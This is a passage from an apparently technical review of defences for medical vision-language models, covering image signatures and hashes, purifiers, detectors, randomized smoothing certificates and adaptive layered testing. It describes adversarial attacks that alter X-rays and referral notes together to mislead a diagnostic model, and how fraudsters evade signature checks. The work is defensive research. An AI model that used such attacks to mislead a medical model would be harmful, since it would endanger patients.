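The insurance fraudster from the section on attackers is therefore the hardest case, because the patient supplies the file. Refusing unsigned uploads would stop that fraud but would also turn away honest patients whose scans come from clinics that don't sign. Accepting them would let the fraudster evade the check, since anyone can strip a signature from a file.

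Nobody seems to have published a count of hospitals that sign their images or check the signatures. The weak security of many internet-facing DICOM services, described in the first section, suggests that few do. Older scanners may be unable to sign images. Without signatures, a hospital can still get part of the benefit by recording a cryptographic hash of every scan at the first server it trusts, then checking the file against that hash when the model requests it. This would catch later changes in the archive but miss any made on the way to that server.

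### Combining layers

Layers help most when they stop different attackers. Signatures can block files that outsiders alter on the network, which leaves the robust encoder and the text screen to deal with people who supply their own images. Stacking two pixel defences has a less certain benefit because the same attacker faces both. Suppose a purifier and a detector each stop 80% of attacks. An attacker who knows about both will look for images that beat both. If the same images did beat both, 20% of attacks would get through, compared with 4% if the two defences failed independently.

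Multi-Shield (Villani, 2025) pairs a classifier trained on attacked images with a module that uses visual and textual information to reject suspicious inputs. Each part is meant to handle attacks that the other would miss. This is plausible, but Lee and Kim's purifier made a retrained classifier less robust, so the benefit needs measuring for each combination of defences.

Malik and colleagues found that extra layers of defence added little to an already robust model. Adding random noise to the input raised the ordinary VLM's accuracy under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models, even when the attacker averaged over the noise. This benefit did not extend to a fully informed attacker. On the robust model, noise brought only small gains because the features of attacked images were already close to those of clean ones.

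*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that separate certificates for the image and the text do not protect against an attacker who changes both. Suppose 90% of noisy copies give the right answer, and the permitted change to either the image or the text could lower that to 60%. Either change alone leaves a correct majority, but both together could push it below half. Their method adds noise to the image and text at once and calculates one guarantee covering both. They tested it on a non-medical safety filter, using cases in which the picture and the words were each harmless but the combination was not. A slightly altered X-ray and a slightly altered referral note could together mislead a medical model in the same way.

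The order of the layers also affects what a certificate covers. If a purifier runs on each copy after smoothing adds noise, it counts as part of the model and the certified radius still applies. If the purifier runs first, it might turn a small change in the original file into a larger one, so the radius applies only to the purified image.

The adaptive test described earlier should therefore attack all the layers at once, in their real order. The tester should repeat it for each route into the system, using a file with a valid signature for an insider and one with whatever the portal accepts for a patient's upload. The tester can then switch off one layer at a time to see which ones contribute. If the attack success rate is the same without the purifier, the hospital can drop it and regain the diagnostic detail it was removing.
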